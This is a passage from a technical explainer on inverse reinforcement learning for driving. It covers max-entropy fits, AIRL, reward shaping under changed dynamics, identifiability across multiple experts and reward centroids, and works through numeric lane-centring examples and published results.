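| Headway risk | exp(−gap/v) | Following too closely |
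| Future distance | exp(−d) | Closeness to another car over the next second, if neither changes speed |
| Collision | 1 or 0 | Hitting a car or kerb |
| Interaction | Σ\|braking of others\| | Forcing other drivers to slow down |

The headway is the gap divided by the speed, which is the time the car would take to reach the current position of the car in front. At 20 m/s, a gap of 40 m gives a headway of two seconds and a risk of 0.14. Halving the gap raises the risk to 0.37, and halving the speed as well brings it back to 0.14.

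Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this predicted drivers' behavior better than learning the weight did. This result is understandable because recordings with hardly any crashes can show that drivers avoid crashes, but not how much worse a crash is than hard braking, for example.

### What a lane-centring weight means

The penalties fitted to the lane example were 1.66 on squared offset and 2.21 on steering effort. Their ratio is 0.75, so the modelled driver would accept up to 0.75 units of extra steering effort to remove one unit of squared offset. The penalty of 1.66 can't be interpreted this way by itself, because it also depends on how consistently the drivers choose.

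The ratio of the two penalties also depends on the units. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both divide each feature by its largest value in the data, so that features measured in metres and in metres per second squared become comparable. In the lane example, the largest totals are 3 for squared offset and 1 for steering effort. Dividing by these totals makes the penalties 4.97 and 2.21, which changes their ratio from 0.75 to 2.25 without changing the reward of any trajectory. A claim that centring "matters twice as much" as smooth steering therefore means little without the scale of each feature.

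Wu and colleagues set the weight on acceleration along the road to 1 and report the other weights relative to it. For cars driving freely, jerk has a weight of 0.363, speed error 0.14 and sideways acceleration 0.001. They conclude that drivers care most about acceleration along the road. Drivers may still care about sideways acceleration despite its tiny weight. On a given path through a roundabout, sideways acceleration follows from the speed, so the other weights may already account for it.

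### Looking only near the recorded drive

Levine and Koltun avoid the full integral by considering only small changes to what the driver did. Their method takes recorded drives, a model of how the car responds to its controls, and features that vary smoothly. It then works as follows:

1. For each recorded drive, calculate how the total reward would change if the driver had steered or accelerated slightly differently. The slopes form a vector g and the curvatures a matrix H.
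2. Treat the reward near the drive as a smooth hill with that slope and curvature. The integral then has an exact solution.
3. Adjust the weights to make the recorded drives more probable, and repeat.

The approximate log-probability of a drive with d control values is

ln P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π

It is high when the drive is close to a peak in the reward, so that small changes in any direction would have made the drive much worse.

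Suppose a car is 1 m off centre and the driver makes a single correction, moving it u metres inwards. If the reward penalises the squared remaining offset with weight a and the squared correction with weight b, it equals −a(1 − u)² − bu². The model predicts that corrections follow a bell curve with mean a/(a + b) and variance 1/(2(a + b)). The average correction therefore determines the ratio of the weights, and the spread determines their size. If recorded corrections average 0.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a is 7.5 and b is 5.

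This method doesn't have to solve the forward problem during learning, and it can learn from drivers who do well locally but not overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. The grid method would treat the long route as a preference, and in a simulated navigation task it didn't find the right reward from such examples, no matter how many it was given.

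However, the method learns nothing from the alternatives a driver rejected. If someone overtakes a parked van, small changes to that path can show how much room the driver likes to leave, but not why the driver didn't wait behind it. The method also can't make good use of a feature that jumps from 0 to 1, such as collision.

Levine and Koltun tested a version with a nonlinear reward in a driving simulator with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. People drove in three styles, and the researchers compared held-out drives with the best paths under each learned reward. The aggressive driver averaged 158.2 km/h, and the best path under the learned reward averaged 158.1. The match was worse for the tailgater, who averaged 115.3 km/h, while the corresponding path averaged 97.5 and spent more time close behind other cars.

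### One best trajectory, or a few dozen candidates

In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used another approximation to learn individual drivers' styles. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a program finds the single best smooth trajectory under the current weights, compares its features with those of the driver's trajectory, then adjusts the weights and searches again. The resulting weights describe one person's driving, so a car could use them to drive like its owner.

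Huang and colleagues object that assuming a single best trajectory is too strong, since people drive imperfectly and often have several good options. In the lane example, one trajectory would have to represent both the 60% who ease back and the 40% who don't. Searching for a new best trajectory after every adjustment is also slow.

Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead replace the integral with a sum over a limited set of candidate trajectories:

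P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ζᵢ))

This gives the problem the same form as the lane example, where the analyst could list every option. The program generates the candidates and measures their features once, before learning starts, so each adjustment of the weights needs only arithmetic. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) also uses samples, but draws new ones as the reward changes by repeatedly nudging a trajectory towards higher reward and adding random noise.

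The candidates have to cover what drivers could plausibly do. Wu and colleagues generate theirs in three steps. A search first finds paths that avoid obstacles and stay near the lane centre. A simulated controller then follows each path, which smooths it into one a car could drive. Finally, the program finds the fastest feasible speed for each path and adds variations around it. When two cars approach the same point, it does this once for yielding and once for going first.

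Their reward contains no term for lane offset because the search already favours the lane centre. The engineers set this preference themselves rather than learning it from the recordings.

Near-duplicate candidates also cause a problem because they inflate the predicted probability of driving that way. Wu and colleagues divide the range of feature values into bins and resample so that each bin holds about the same number of candidates. Resampling reduced the average error for free driving from 0.26 m to 0.21 m. For merging, it made the observed drives more probable but left the average error about the same.

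### Personal rewards on a Los Angeles highway

Huang and colleagues used the method to ask whether drivers differ enough to need separate rewards. Their data, from the public NGSIM vehicle recordings, covered 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640 m stretch of US Highway 101. It included nearly 3,000 vehicles, with each vehicle's position recorded ten times per second.

For each five-second scene, the program generated about 30 candidate trajectories, each a smooth polynomial curve from the start to a different end point. The end points combined up to 11 final speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, with up to three final positions: the current one, the lane to the left and the lane to the right.

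It then simulated each candidate in traffic. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths unless the simulated car came too close in front of them. Then a standard car-following formula made them brake. Without this reaction, many lane changes would end in a simulated crash, even though a real driver behind would make room. When the researchers switched the reaction off, the learned rewards fitted the training scenes slightly better but new scenes worse.

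They learned a personal reward for each of 100 vehicles, training on 35 scenes per vehicle and testing on 15 others. They also learned one general reward from 150 scenes involving 20 vehicles. They measured error as the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest endpoint of the model's three most probable candidate trajectories.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
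| Personal rewards | 2.07 m |
| General reward | 2.68 m |
| Standard formulas for following and lane changes | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The personal rewards reduced the error by 23% compared with the general one. The gap between the learned rewards and the two simple models is larger, partly because the scoring allowed the learned rewards three attempts and the simple models only one each.

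The 23% should also be treated with caution. A car crossed the section in 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut each crossing into 50 five-second scenes, so the scenes must overlap heavily. Because they chose the test scenes at random, most of these share some seconds of driving with training scenes from the same car. A personal reward could therefore benefit from having been fitted to almost the same traffic.

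The simulation also used the recorded movements of the other cars, which a planner on the road can't know in advance. When forecasts replaced these recordings, the error was 2.32 m with personal rewards and 2.72 m with the general reward, which reduced the advantage of personal rewards to 15%. Personal rewards depended more on accurate forecasts than the general reward did.

Huang and colleagues add that their reward may be suited only to ranking candidate trajectories like those used to learn it. They leave open whether it would produce sensible driving if an algorithm could search freely for any high-scoring trajectory.

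### Four methods at the same roundabouts

Wu and colleagues compared their sampling method with the local approximation, the single-best-trajectory method and guided cost learning. Guided cost learning trains one neural network as the reward and another as a policy that generates the sample trajectories. It took raw trajectories as input, while the other methods used hand-designed features.

The training data were 80 drives straight across one roundabout and 150 pairs of cars meeting at the entrance to another. The researchers tested each learned reward on further drives at the same places, and then on merging roads with a different layout. The table gives the average distance from the driver's actual path and the training time for free driving.

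| Method | Free driving, same place | Free driving, new place | Merging, same place | Merging, new place | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 m | 0.74 m | 0.066 m | 0.072 m | 6 minutes |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 m | 0.89 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | 30 hours |
| Local approximation | 0.23 m | 0.90 m | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 1 hour |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 m | 46.70 m | 1.53 m | 4.69 m | 40 minutes |

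The methods with hand-made features transferred to new roads much better than the neural network, but their errors in free driving still more than tripled. The rewards for merging transferred well, perhaps because the distance to the other car means much the same at any junction.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets may have been too small for a neural network, so the result doesn't count against neural networks in general. They also didn't test a cloned policy, so the comparison shows which kind of reward transferred best, but not whether any of the rewards would beat copying the driver.

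### Learning the features as well

With enough recordings, a neural network can replace the hand-made features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train one with the maximum-entropy method. The network takes in a description of each grid cell and produces that cell's reward. The gradient for its weights θ has two parts:

∇ℓ(θ) = (μ_D − E[μ]) × ∂r/∂θ

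Here μ_D is how often the drivers visited each cell, and E[μ] is how often the model predicts they would visit it under the current reward. If drivers visited a cell more often than predicted, its reward should rise. The second part of the formula, which standard neural-network software calculates, gives the change in the network's weights that would raise it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features instead of a network, the formula reduces to the original difference in feature expectations.

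*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied this to a converted golf cart that carried people along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. Over a year, 13 people drove it for more than 120 km, which gave over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m each. Laser scanners measured the surroundings, and a program divided the area around the cart into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the network received the average height, the variation in height and whether the cell was visible to the scanners.

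The researchers compared the result with a cost function they had carefully designed by hand. They set each threshold so that no path through an obstacle counted as safe. At those thresholds, the hand-designed function rejected 44% of the paths that people had driven, while the best network rejected 21%.

In another test, one scanner was misaligned, and an error of as little as one degree could make flat ground look like an obstacle. The hand-made function rejected 97% of the driven paths, while the network rejected 53%. The network did better because the demonstrations showed people driving straight over these apparent obstacles.

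The test paths were a random 5% of a set in which trajectories partly overlapped, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs in unfamiliar places. The network's output was also imprecise at the edges of obstacles, since people mostly drove in the middle of the path. The method still needs a grid, which the researchers kept manageable by leaving out speed, so the network learned where to drive and a separate program set the speed.

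### Training a reward against a policy

Adversarial methods, like the one tested on Shanghai taxi routes, need neither a grid nor a list of candidates. The policy drives in simulation and earns a higher reward when the second network, called the discriminator, scores its driving as more human.

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), this reward is useful only during training. If the policy matches the drivers perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, and it gives every action a score of one half. The reward is then the same for all actions, so the analyst has a policy but cannot use the reward for planning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports that GAIL produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than cloning on the NGSIM highway data, particularly over longer periods.

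Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps something reusable by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The discriminator learns only f, since the policy's probability π is put directly into the formula. When D reaches one half, exp f equals π, so f still measures how likely the driver was to choose each action. In the lane example, a driver a metre off centre moves halfway back twice as often as all the way back, so f is 0.69 higher for moving halfway. Splitting f further is meant to isolate a reward that still applies when the car or road behaves differently.

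The two networks can be hard to balance. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses AIRL to train simulated traffic and describes one way this training can fail. A discriminator that is usually right gives the policy a negative reward at most moments. If the average is −0.5 and 40 moments remain, continuing to drive gives a total reward of −20, while crashing ends the simulation and avoids those negative rewards. A better discriminator therefore weakens the policy's incentive to avoid crashing. The paper proposes adding a bonus at every moment and adjusting it during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level.

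### Rewards from demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

AIRL has more difficulty as the amount of data grows. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network in four ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from over 1,500 hours of driving in four cities. The table gives closed-loop scores when the other cars repeat their recorded movements and when they react to the tested car.

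| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Distance from the recorded driver | 90.4 | 86.5 |

AIRL did much better than cloning in reactive traffic, but it was unstable even with two standard remedies. The best method uses a reward that follows the driver's recording directly. At each moment, the policy earns

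r = α₃ exp(−α₁δ/κ) + (1 − α₃) exp(−α₂|v − v_driver|)

where δ is its distance from the driver's position at that moment, κ is how far the driver moved since the previous one, and the three α values are settings that the researchers chose. Dividing by κ makes the reward more tolerant at high speed. With ten moments a second and α₁ = 1, being 1 m away earns 0.61 on the position term at 20 m/s but only 0.14 at 5 m/s. A simulated drive ends with a penalty if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the driver.

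The policy learns to recover from its own mistakes because it drives in simulation during training. In reactive traffic, it scored 3.2 points higher than the previous best planner trained by imitation.

This is the strongest recent result for a driving reward derived from demonstrations, but the method doesn't infer what the driver wanted. Its reward can't distinguish a driver who moved left to avoid a cyclist from one who drifted. The reward can also be computed only where there is a recording to measure from, so on a new road the car has only the trained policy.

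The term "inverse reinforcement learning" is also used more loosely now. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a network that predicts how a simulator would score a planned path on collisions, traffic lights, progress and other rules. People wrote those rules, and the benchmark fixes their weights, so the trade-offs in this reward don't come from drivers. *TreeIRL* (2025) is closer to the original idea because it combines a search over possible manoeuvres with a reward learned from human driving.

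## Why can a learned reward apply to states no driver visited?

A reward built from features, unlike one that measures the distance to a recorded driver, has a value wherever the car can measure those features. The argument that such a reward generalises has three steps. A feature such as the offset from the lane centre keeps its meaning in a state no driver visited. The features have only a few weights, so recordings from many states all help to estimate them. A planner then works out which actions earn the most reward from the new state.

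A cloned policy, by contrast, has to extrapolate the expert's actions to new states. In the city-crossing example from Gammelli and colleagues, a preference for fast roads still applies at a junction the expert never visited, but a copied right turn doesn't help there.

### A car two metres off centre

Every drive in the lane example began 1 m off centre. The maximum-entropy fit gave penalties of 1.657 on squared offset and 2.215 on steering effort. Suppose the car starts 2 m off centre, with the same three choices of staying, easing back in two equal steps or returning at once.

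| Trajectory | Offsets (m) | Sum of squared offsets | Sum of squared changes | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 0 | −19.88 | 0.07% |
| Ease back | 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | −12.71 | 94.05% |
| Return at once | 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | −15.48 | 5.88% |

For easing back, the squared offsets are 4, 1 and 0, and the two one-metre changes add 2 to the steering effort. The reward is therefore −1.657 × 5 − 2.215 × 2, or about −12.71. The maximum-entropy formula then gives the probabilities.

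Doubling every distance multiplies every squared total by four, so the gaps between the rewards quadruple and the odds are raised to the fourth power. From 1 m, easing back was twice as common as returning at once and six times as common as staying. From 2 m, easing back is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely as returning at once and 6⁴ = 1,296 times as likely as staying. The predicted share of drivers who stay falls from 10% to less than 0.1%, although no recording shows what drivers do at 2 m.

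A clone that stores action frequencies has no entry for an offset of 2 m. If it uses the frequencies from the nearest recorded offset, it stays where it is in 18% of its first decisions and never moves more than a metre at once. The linear clone does better, moving to 0.8 m, because its correction grows with the offset. Like the reward, the linear clone depends on a form that the analyst chose.

Now suppose a lorry alongside blocks the way back for one moment. The planner waits and then moves in by 1 m, because that plan scores −17.12, compared with −19.88 for staying throughout and −22.11 for waiting and then moving in by 2 m. The linear clone's only input is the offset, so it steers into the lorry. A clone with a camera could learn to wait, but only if its recordings included enough similar situations.

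### What has to hold at two metres

The calculation depends on four conditions, and the recordings from 1 m can't confirm that any of them holds at 2 m.

The features have to include everything relevant to the new state. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 2 m off centre has its midpoint past the line and may face oncoming traffic. The example's reward has no term for this. Adding one would not be enough, because drivers who never crossed the line provide little evidence of how to weight it.

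The reward's form also has to hold outside the data, because a different penalty on offset could fit the drives from 1 m equally well but give different probabilities at 2 m. The 94% figure also depends on drivers' choices being as noisy at 2 m as at 1 m, relative to the reward at stake.

The model of the car and road has to be accurate in the new state. If the outer part of the road is loose gravel, a planned move from 2 m to 1 m may take the car only to 1.5 m. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that even an accurately estimated reward and extensive training may not produce good performance if the model of the environment is poor.

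Finally, the planner has to find good trajectories. If its only options were to stay or return at once, it would swerve 2 m in a single moment. But if it can choose any offset at each moment, the trajectory with the highest reward has offsets of 2, 0.92 and 0.53 m, which leaves the car half a metre off centre. None of the recorded drivers stopped short like that, but the fit didn't include such trajectories. The search should therefore cover the same kinds of trajectory during learning and planning.

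### When the car or road behaves differently

At 2 m on an ordinary road, the state is new, but the car still responds to steering as it did in the recordings. A wet road or a heavier car changes the transition probabilities, so the same action has a different result. Gammelli and colleagues note that an expert's best policy may not be the best one for a robot with different dynamics or capabilities. A planner can plan again with a new model of the car, but it also needs a reward that still describes what the driver cared about.

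Shaping makes this difficult. A shaping term adds the change in a potential Φ to the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged on the recorded road. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the learned reward depends on the state and action:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + βΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

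Here T(s, a) is the state that the action led to in the recordings. On a different road the action leads to a different state, but the formula still contains the recorded one.

The centring driver from the earlier shaping example shows how much this can matter. That driver had a weight of −1 on both squared offset and steering effort, with β = 0.9 and Φ equal to −10 times the squared offset. Let x be the offset and u the distance the driver steers inwards. In still air the next offset is x − u, so the shaped reward is

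−x² − u² − 9(x − u)² + 10x² = 18xu − 10u²

In still air, a planner drives the same way with the original reward and the shaped reward. If a steady crosswind pushes the car 0.1 m sideways at every moment, holding any position takes 0.1 m of steering. The table compares two plans in this crosswind for a car that starts at the lane centre and drives indefinitely.

| Plan | Original reward, still air | Shaped reward, still air | Original reward, crosswind | Shaped reward, crosswind |
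|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the centre | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Move 1 m downwind and stay there | −10 | −10 | −9.9 | 7.2 |

To move 1 m downwind, the car steers 0.9 m outwards and the wind pushes it the remaining 0.1 m, which earns a shaped reward of −10 × 0.81 = −8.1. Holding that position then earns 18 × 1 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.01 = 1.7 at every moment, or 17 in total with discounting. The plan's total is −8.1 + 0.9 × 17 = 7.2.

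With the shaped reward, the car therefore leaves the lane centre and stays a metre downwind, constantly steering into the wind. The reward includes a bonus for steering towards the centre, because that steering moved the car closer in still air. In the crosswind, the car can keep receiving the bonus without getting any closer. If the shaping term used the offset the car actually reached, it would cancel in the wind as well.

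Rawat and Rust give an extreme case where an action's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the driver's policy, r̂(s, a) = ln π(a | s). This reward fits any recording perfectly, whatever the driver wanted. In the soft Bellman equations it gives V(s) = 0 in every state, because the probabilities sum to one and ln 1 = 0. This holds for any transition probabilities, so a planner that uses these equations repeats the driver's old action frequencies on every road, just as cloning would.

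### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to stop the reward from depending on the action. In AIRL, they split the discriminator's learned function f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward to keep, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" considers the case where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the true reward depends only on the state. It proves that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the driver's value function V plus a constant. After training, the analyst can discard h and plan with g on a different road.

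The restriction works because a shaping term usually depends on where the action leads. If g contained such a term, the term would have to be the same whichever action the driver took, so all the states reachable from s in one move would need the same potential. In the lane example, a car at 1 m can move to 1, 0.5 or 0 m, so these three offsets must share a potential and the shaping term becomes a constant. Call two states linked if both can be reached in one move from the same state. The general requirement, which Fu and colleagues call decomposability, is that chains of these links connect all the states.

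Driving doesn't fit these assumptions well. The drivers in the lane example dislike steering, which is an action. An analyst could try to add steering to the state by storing the last movement of the wheel, but each state in this example would then determine the offset the car came from. No chain of links would connect states reached from different offsets, so decomposability would fail. Rawat and Rust add that AIRL separates reward from shaping only approximately if outcomes are random or the reward depends on actions.

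Fu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with experts they had trained on a known reward. In one maze, they moved a wall so that the agent had to go around it on the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could depend on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In a harder test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the altered robot learned to crawl and scored 130. It scored 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 when it used a policy copied from the intact robot. The learned reward was therefore useful after the change, but much less effective than the true reward.

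Preventing the reward from depending on actions can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On another simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it couldn't. An engineer may have to choose between a reward that reproduces the recorded driving closely and one that is more likely to transfer.

### Recording drivers under several conditions

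More varied recordings can narrow the possible rewards without this restriction. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered two agents who share the same reward and choose noisily, as in the maximum-entropy model. If the agents' transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, their combined behavior determines the reward up to a constant.

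In the lane example, a recording of drivers in the crosswind would show them staying near the centre. Under the shaped reward they would drift a metre downwind, so the recording would rule that reward out. It is also possible that no single reward fits all the recordings. People who drive on ice may be a different group from those who drive on dry roads, or may want something different on ice. In either case, the theorem's assumption of a shared reward is false.

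Differences in how much drivers discount the future can help in the same way. According to Cao and colleagues, these differences are always enough in linear-quadratic problems such as lane centring, where the state responds linearly to actions and the penalties are squared. The shaping term in the crosswind example cancels only when the discount factor is 0.9. For a driver with a factor of 0.5, part of the term remains, and the shaped reward predicts the driving that an offset penalty nine times too large would produce.

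However, analysts can't observe a driver's discount factor directly in a recording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small artificial problem with two experts in which every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. A reward that fits both experts perfectly may therefore transfer poorly if the analyst has guessed their discount factors wrongly.

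Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for whether two conditions differ enough. Each condition leaves one unknown potential per state, so three offsets recorded in two conditions leave six unknowns. The recordings provide linear equations in these unknowns, and they determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of those equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For three offsets, the required rank is five.

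The rank test gives a yes or no, but a yes isn't enough when data is limited, because small errors can have large effects. For example, if two lines on a map cross at 60 degrees, shifting one by 1 mm moves the crossing point by 1.2 mm. If they cross at 5 degrees, the same shift moves it by 11.5 mm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use principal angles, which extend this idea to higher dimensions. The smallest principal angle between two transition laws is always zero, so their result uses the second smallest. The larger this angle is, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment. If the transition laws are similar, all the angles are small, so recordings from a dry road and a slightly damp one may add little to each other.

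### Choosing which conditions to record

Expert demonstrations are expensive, so it helps to choose the conditions for them well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to make this choice. They suggest that a driving simulator could easily vary the road conditions while a skilled person drives. After some demonstrations under each set of dynamics, the algorithm repeatedly selects the dynamics under which another demonstration would provide the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

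The loss from using a learned reward under new dynamics provably has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias that remains however many demonstrations there are, because some parts of the reward matter under the new dynamics but are not revealed by any of the recorded dynamics. For example, more driving on dry roads would not reveal a part of the reward that affects driving only on ice. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's level of randomness is known, although an extension allows for errors in that level.

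The researchers tested the method on random decision processes with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and they then measured its worst loss (lower is better) over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The training dynamics either all differed from one another by about the same amount or included both similar and very different ones.

| Method | Dynamics recorded | Loss, equally different | Loss, mixed |
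|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned reward | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learned reward, each set of dynamics in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, algorithm chooses from the start | Ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With recordings from only one set of dynamics, the learned reward did worse than cloning when the dynamics changed. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that a reward always transfers better than a policy. The test was harder than driving in one respect, because the researchers gave each state its own feature, so a method could not apply what it learned about one state to another. In the lane example, the same two weights apply at every offset.

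The algorithm's choices helped most when the training dynamics were mixed, because taking each set in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. In a separate test with 100 mazes, letting the algorithm choose from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal and so wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable places were equally rewarding.

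Often, all the available recordings come from one set of conditions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how to use such recordings to plan for new settings, including ones with an extra constraint, such as a limit on energy use. Many methods pick one of the rewards that fit the recordings, which works only if that reward is a good one. Guarding against the worst possible reward can make the car too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the average of the rewards that fit, within certain bounds. A policy's expected reward under this average equals the average of its expected rewards under each one, so the policy that maximizes the average reward does best on average across all of them.

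Averaging candidate rewards reduces, but does not eliminate, the damage from a bad one. In the crosswind example, a planner that can choose any offset settles about 1 cm off centre with the original reward, 1.01 m off with the shaped one, and 0.51 m off with the average of the two. The bounds on the candidate rewards also affect the result. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward within fixed bounds favours some policies before any demonstrations arrive, even though it looks neutral.

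### Does the planner deserve the credit?

The planner and its model, rather than the learned reward, might explain the good behaviour at 2 m. The planner uses a model of how the car moves to compare the results of different actions, which an ordinary clone cannot do. A planner with a sensible hand-written penalty would also have brought the car back to the centre.

The objection is partly right. In the companion study of Pittsburgh taxis, choosing the fastest route predicted drivers' routes better than counting their past turns did. Learned costs that depend on context improved the match by about the same amount again, so planning with a map accounts for roughly half the total improvement.

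Other results separate the reward's effect from the planner's more clearly. When Ziebart and colleagues searched for the lowest-cost route, learned costs matched more trips than hand-set costs based on speed. Both searches used the same map, so the difference came from the costs. In Villin and colleagues' experiment, the planner always had the correct model of the new dynamics, but the loss still ranged from 2.86 to 18.18, depending on which recordings the reward came from. In theory, even a perfect planner with a perfect model only repeats the clone's actions when given the logarithmic reward.

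How well imitation would do with equally varied training is less clear. Villin and colleagues included RIME, a method that learns one policy from experts under several sets of dynamics. When the training dynamics were equally different, RIME's loss was 4.91, much closer to the 3.15 of a reward learned by taking turns than to the 15.05 of the clone trained on one set. Much of the advantage over the clone in that test could therefore be gained without learning a reward. With the mixed dynamics, however, RIME's loss was 24.47, worse than the clone's 20.01 and almost twice the 12.63 of the best learned reward.

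## When does a learned reward mislead outside the demonstrations?

A learned reward can reproduce every recorded drive and still lead a car to drive badly in a state no driver visited. In the lane example, the penalty on squared offset predicted that 94% of drivers would ease back from 2 m off centre. The analyst chose to square the offset, and the 94% figure depends on that choice.

### Two penalties that fit the same drives

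Suppose the analyst uses absolute offset instead and leaves steering effort squared. From 1 m, the offset totals are now 3 for staying, 1.5 for easing back and 1 for returning at once. With a penalty of a on absolute offset and b on steering effort, the maximum-entropy equations become

ln(60/10) = 1.5a − 0.5b

ln(60/30) = 0.5b − 0.5a

Adding them gives a ≈ 2.48, so b ≈ 3.87. Like the squared penalty, these penalties reproduce the drivers' 10%, 60% and 30% exactly, but from 2 m the two rewards give different predictions.

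| Trajectory from 2 m | Reward, absolute offset | Probability, absolute offset | Probability, squared offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −14.91 | 57.0% | 0.07% |
| Ease back | −15.20 | 42.8% | 94.05% |
| Return at once | −20.45 | 0.2% | 5.88% |

Doubling the distance doubles the absolute offsets but quadruples the steering effort, so the steering penalty for a large correction grows faster than the offset penalty it avoids. A planner that chose the best of these three trajectories would leave the car 2 m off centre, with its midpoint over the lane line. If it could choose any offset at each moment, it would finish 1.04 m off centre, compared with 0.53 m under the squared penalty.

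Telling the two rewards apart requires recordings from offsets other than 1 m, because both already fit the 1 m recordings perfectly. Observing a single driver stay at 2 m would favour the absolute penalty by a factor of almost 800. It is safer to collect data at half a metre, where the squared penalty predicts that 26% of drivers stay and the absolute penalty predicts 10%. But a third penalty could match the drives from both half a metre and 1 m and still differ at 2 m, so the analyst needs some recordings from near the states where the car will use the reward.

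### Averaging the rewards that fit

Without those recordings, a planner can hedge by averaging the two rewards. Easing back scores 7.17 units higher than staying at 2 m under the squared penalty and only 0.29 lower under the absolute penalty, so it has the higher average.

This works because the analyst has narrowed the candidates to two sensible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which they call the reward centroid. For an expert who always takes the best action, the centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions. In a state the expert never visited, their estimate assigns every action the same reward, 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

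Suppose a driver always eases back towards the centre, and the car starts 2 m away from it. Moving in by 1 m and lurching the full 2 m have equal value to the planner, because both earn 1/A and bring the car to a recorded state, from which it can copy the driver. The centroid contains no penalty on steering effort, although such a penalty might be why the driver eases back.

If a driver follows the maximum-causal-entropy model and the recordings cover every state, the centroid reward is ln π(a | s), the log of the probability that the driver takes action a in state s. A soft planner using this reward repeats the driver's old action frequencies on any road.

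Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid, the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, is optimal under the true reward in the recorded environment if their model of the expert is correct. They tested new environments on 10-by-10 grids where each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. Averaging the rewards avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but it also gives up the assumptions about features that let a reward extrapolate.

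### Rewards that peak around the recorded drives

A neural network can learn a reward without hand-made features, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between squared and absolute offset. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods using such networks tend to learn high rewards along the demonstrations and low rewards everywhere else.

The maximum-entropy gradient raises a state's reward only if experts visited the state more often than the model predicts, so the reward of an unvisited state can only fall. Once the reward is low enough for the model to avoid the state, the gradient is close to zero and the reward barely changes. Unvisited states therefore end up with similarly low rewards, which give a car that reaches them little indication of which way to go. A reward that is a weighted sum of features largely avoids this problem because the same weights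 apply in every state.

BC-IRL trains the reward differently:

1. A policy acts in simulation and improves slightly under the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the improved policy's actions with the expert's actions in the recorded states, using the squared-error loss from behavioural cloning.
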